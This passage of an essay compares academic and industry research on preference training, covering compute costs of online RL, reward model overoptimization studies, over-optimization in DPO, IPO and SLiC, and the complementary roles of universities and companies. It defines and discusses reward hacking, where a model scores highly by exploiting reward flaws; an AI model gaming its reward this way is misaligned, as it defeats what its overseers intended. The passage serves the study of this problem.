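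This test is limited because most academics who took up online training in 2025 also switched from chat preferences to problems with checkable answers, which don't require a reward model. Running a reward model can double the number of GPUs needed. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer what people are thinking, used four H100s for its GRPO runs, but in one setting it needed four more just to run a 235-billion-parameter reward model. So budgets may have continued to steer researchers, this time toward the kind of online training they could afford. The work from 2025 shows that academics could do online research on small models, but not that they could have matched a company's work on human preferences.

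### What offline research missed

The most obvious gap for alignment research is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what people wanted. Researchers who use only offline DPO can't observe it, because offline DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

OpenAI had studied reward model overoptimization before DPO existed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels and then optimized a policy against the proxy. This let them see when the gold-standard score stopped following the proxy score, and they found that the pattern changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model.

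A university group could have done some of this work on a small budget. Gao and colleagues also optimized by sampling many answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, which requires generating text but not training a policy. Low budgets therefore can't fully explain any neglect of the subject.

Small online experiments can also raise questions about rewards that DPO training on a fixed dataset doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. One of its three reward designs gave credit only for answers that exactly matched the correct one, while another gave partial credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward did worst of the three with every random seed, even when the test itself was exact matching.

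### What offline research found

Researchers also found a form of over-optimization in offline methods. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with DPO, IPO and SLiC, the loss from SLiC-HF. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and loss, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, which allows more movement, many runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

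The win rates followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the results. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls beyond it. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well as the formula. The formula's good fit therefore doesn't prove that the two problems have the same cause.

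Rafailov and colleagues think the causes differ between RLHF and DPO. In RLHF, training moves the policy toward answers that the reward model scores incorrectly. In DPO, the preference pairs cover too few answers, so the loss can reach its minimum even if the model mostly gives harmful answers that appear in none of the pairs. In a toy experiment with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

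The largest model over-optimized less than the smallest, which began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO limited over-optimization best, and correcting for answer length did not eliminate it. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs was a good predictor of which model wrote the best summaries.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" tested three losses at seven values of $\beta$ and three model sizes, which makes 63 combinations. DPO's low cost made this possible, since a university team would have struggled to run that many with PPO. The paper's finding that removing the reward model doesn't remove over-optimization also matters beyond DPO.

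Work like this supports a more favorable view, that universities and companies divide the labor of research usefully. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI conference papers by the two groups. Company-only papers from 2015 were 74% more likely than academic ones to be among the most cited, and in 2022 companies produced 25 leading models while universities produced 2. But academic papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways. The typical academic paper in 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the typical company paper on the study's main measure of this.

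DPO fits that description well. It combined a known result from reinforcement learning with a 1952 model of comparisons, and companies went on to use it. The findings on over-optimization and likelihood displacement also fit. The DPO variants fit less well, because Liang and colleagues measure novelty by which works a paper cites together, and a paper that proposes a new loss and cites DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO is citing the same works as many earlier papers.
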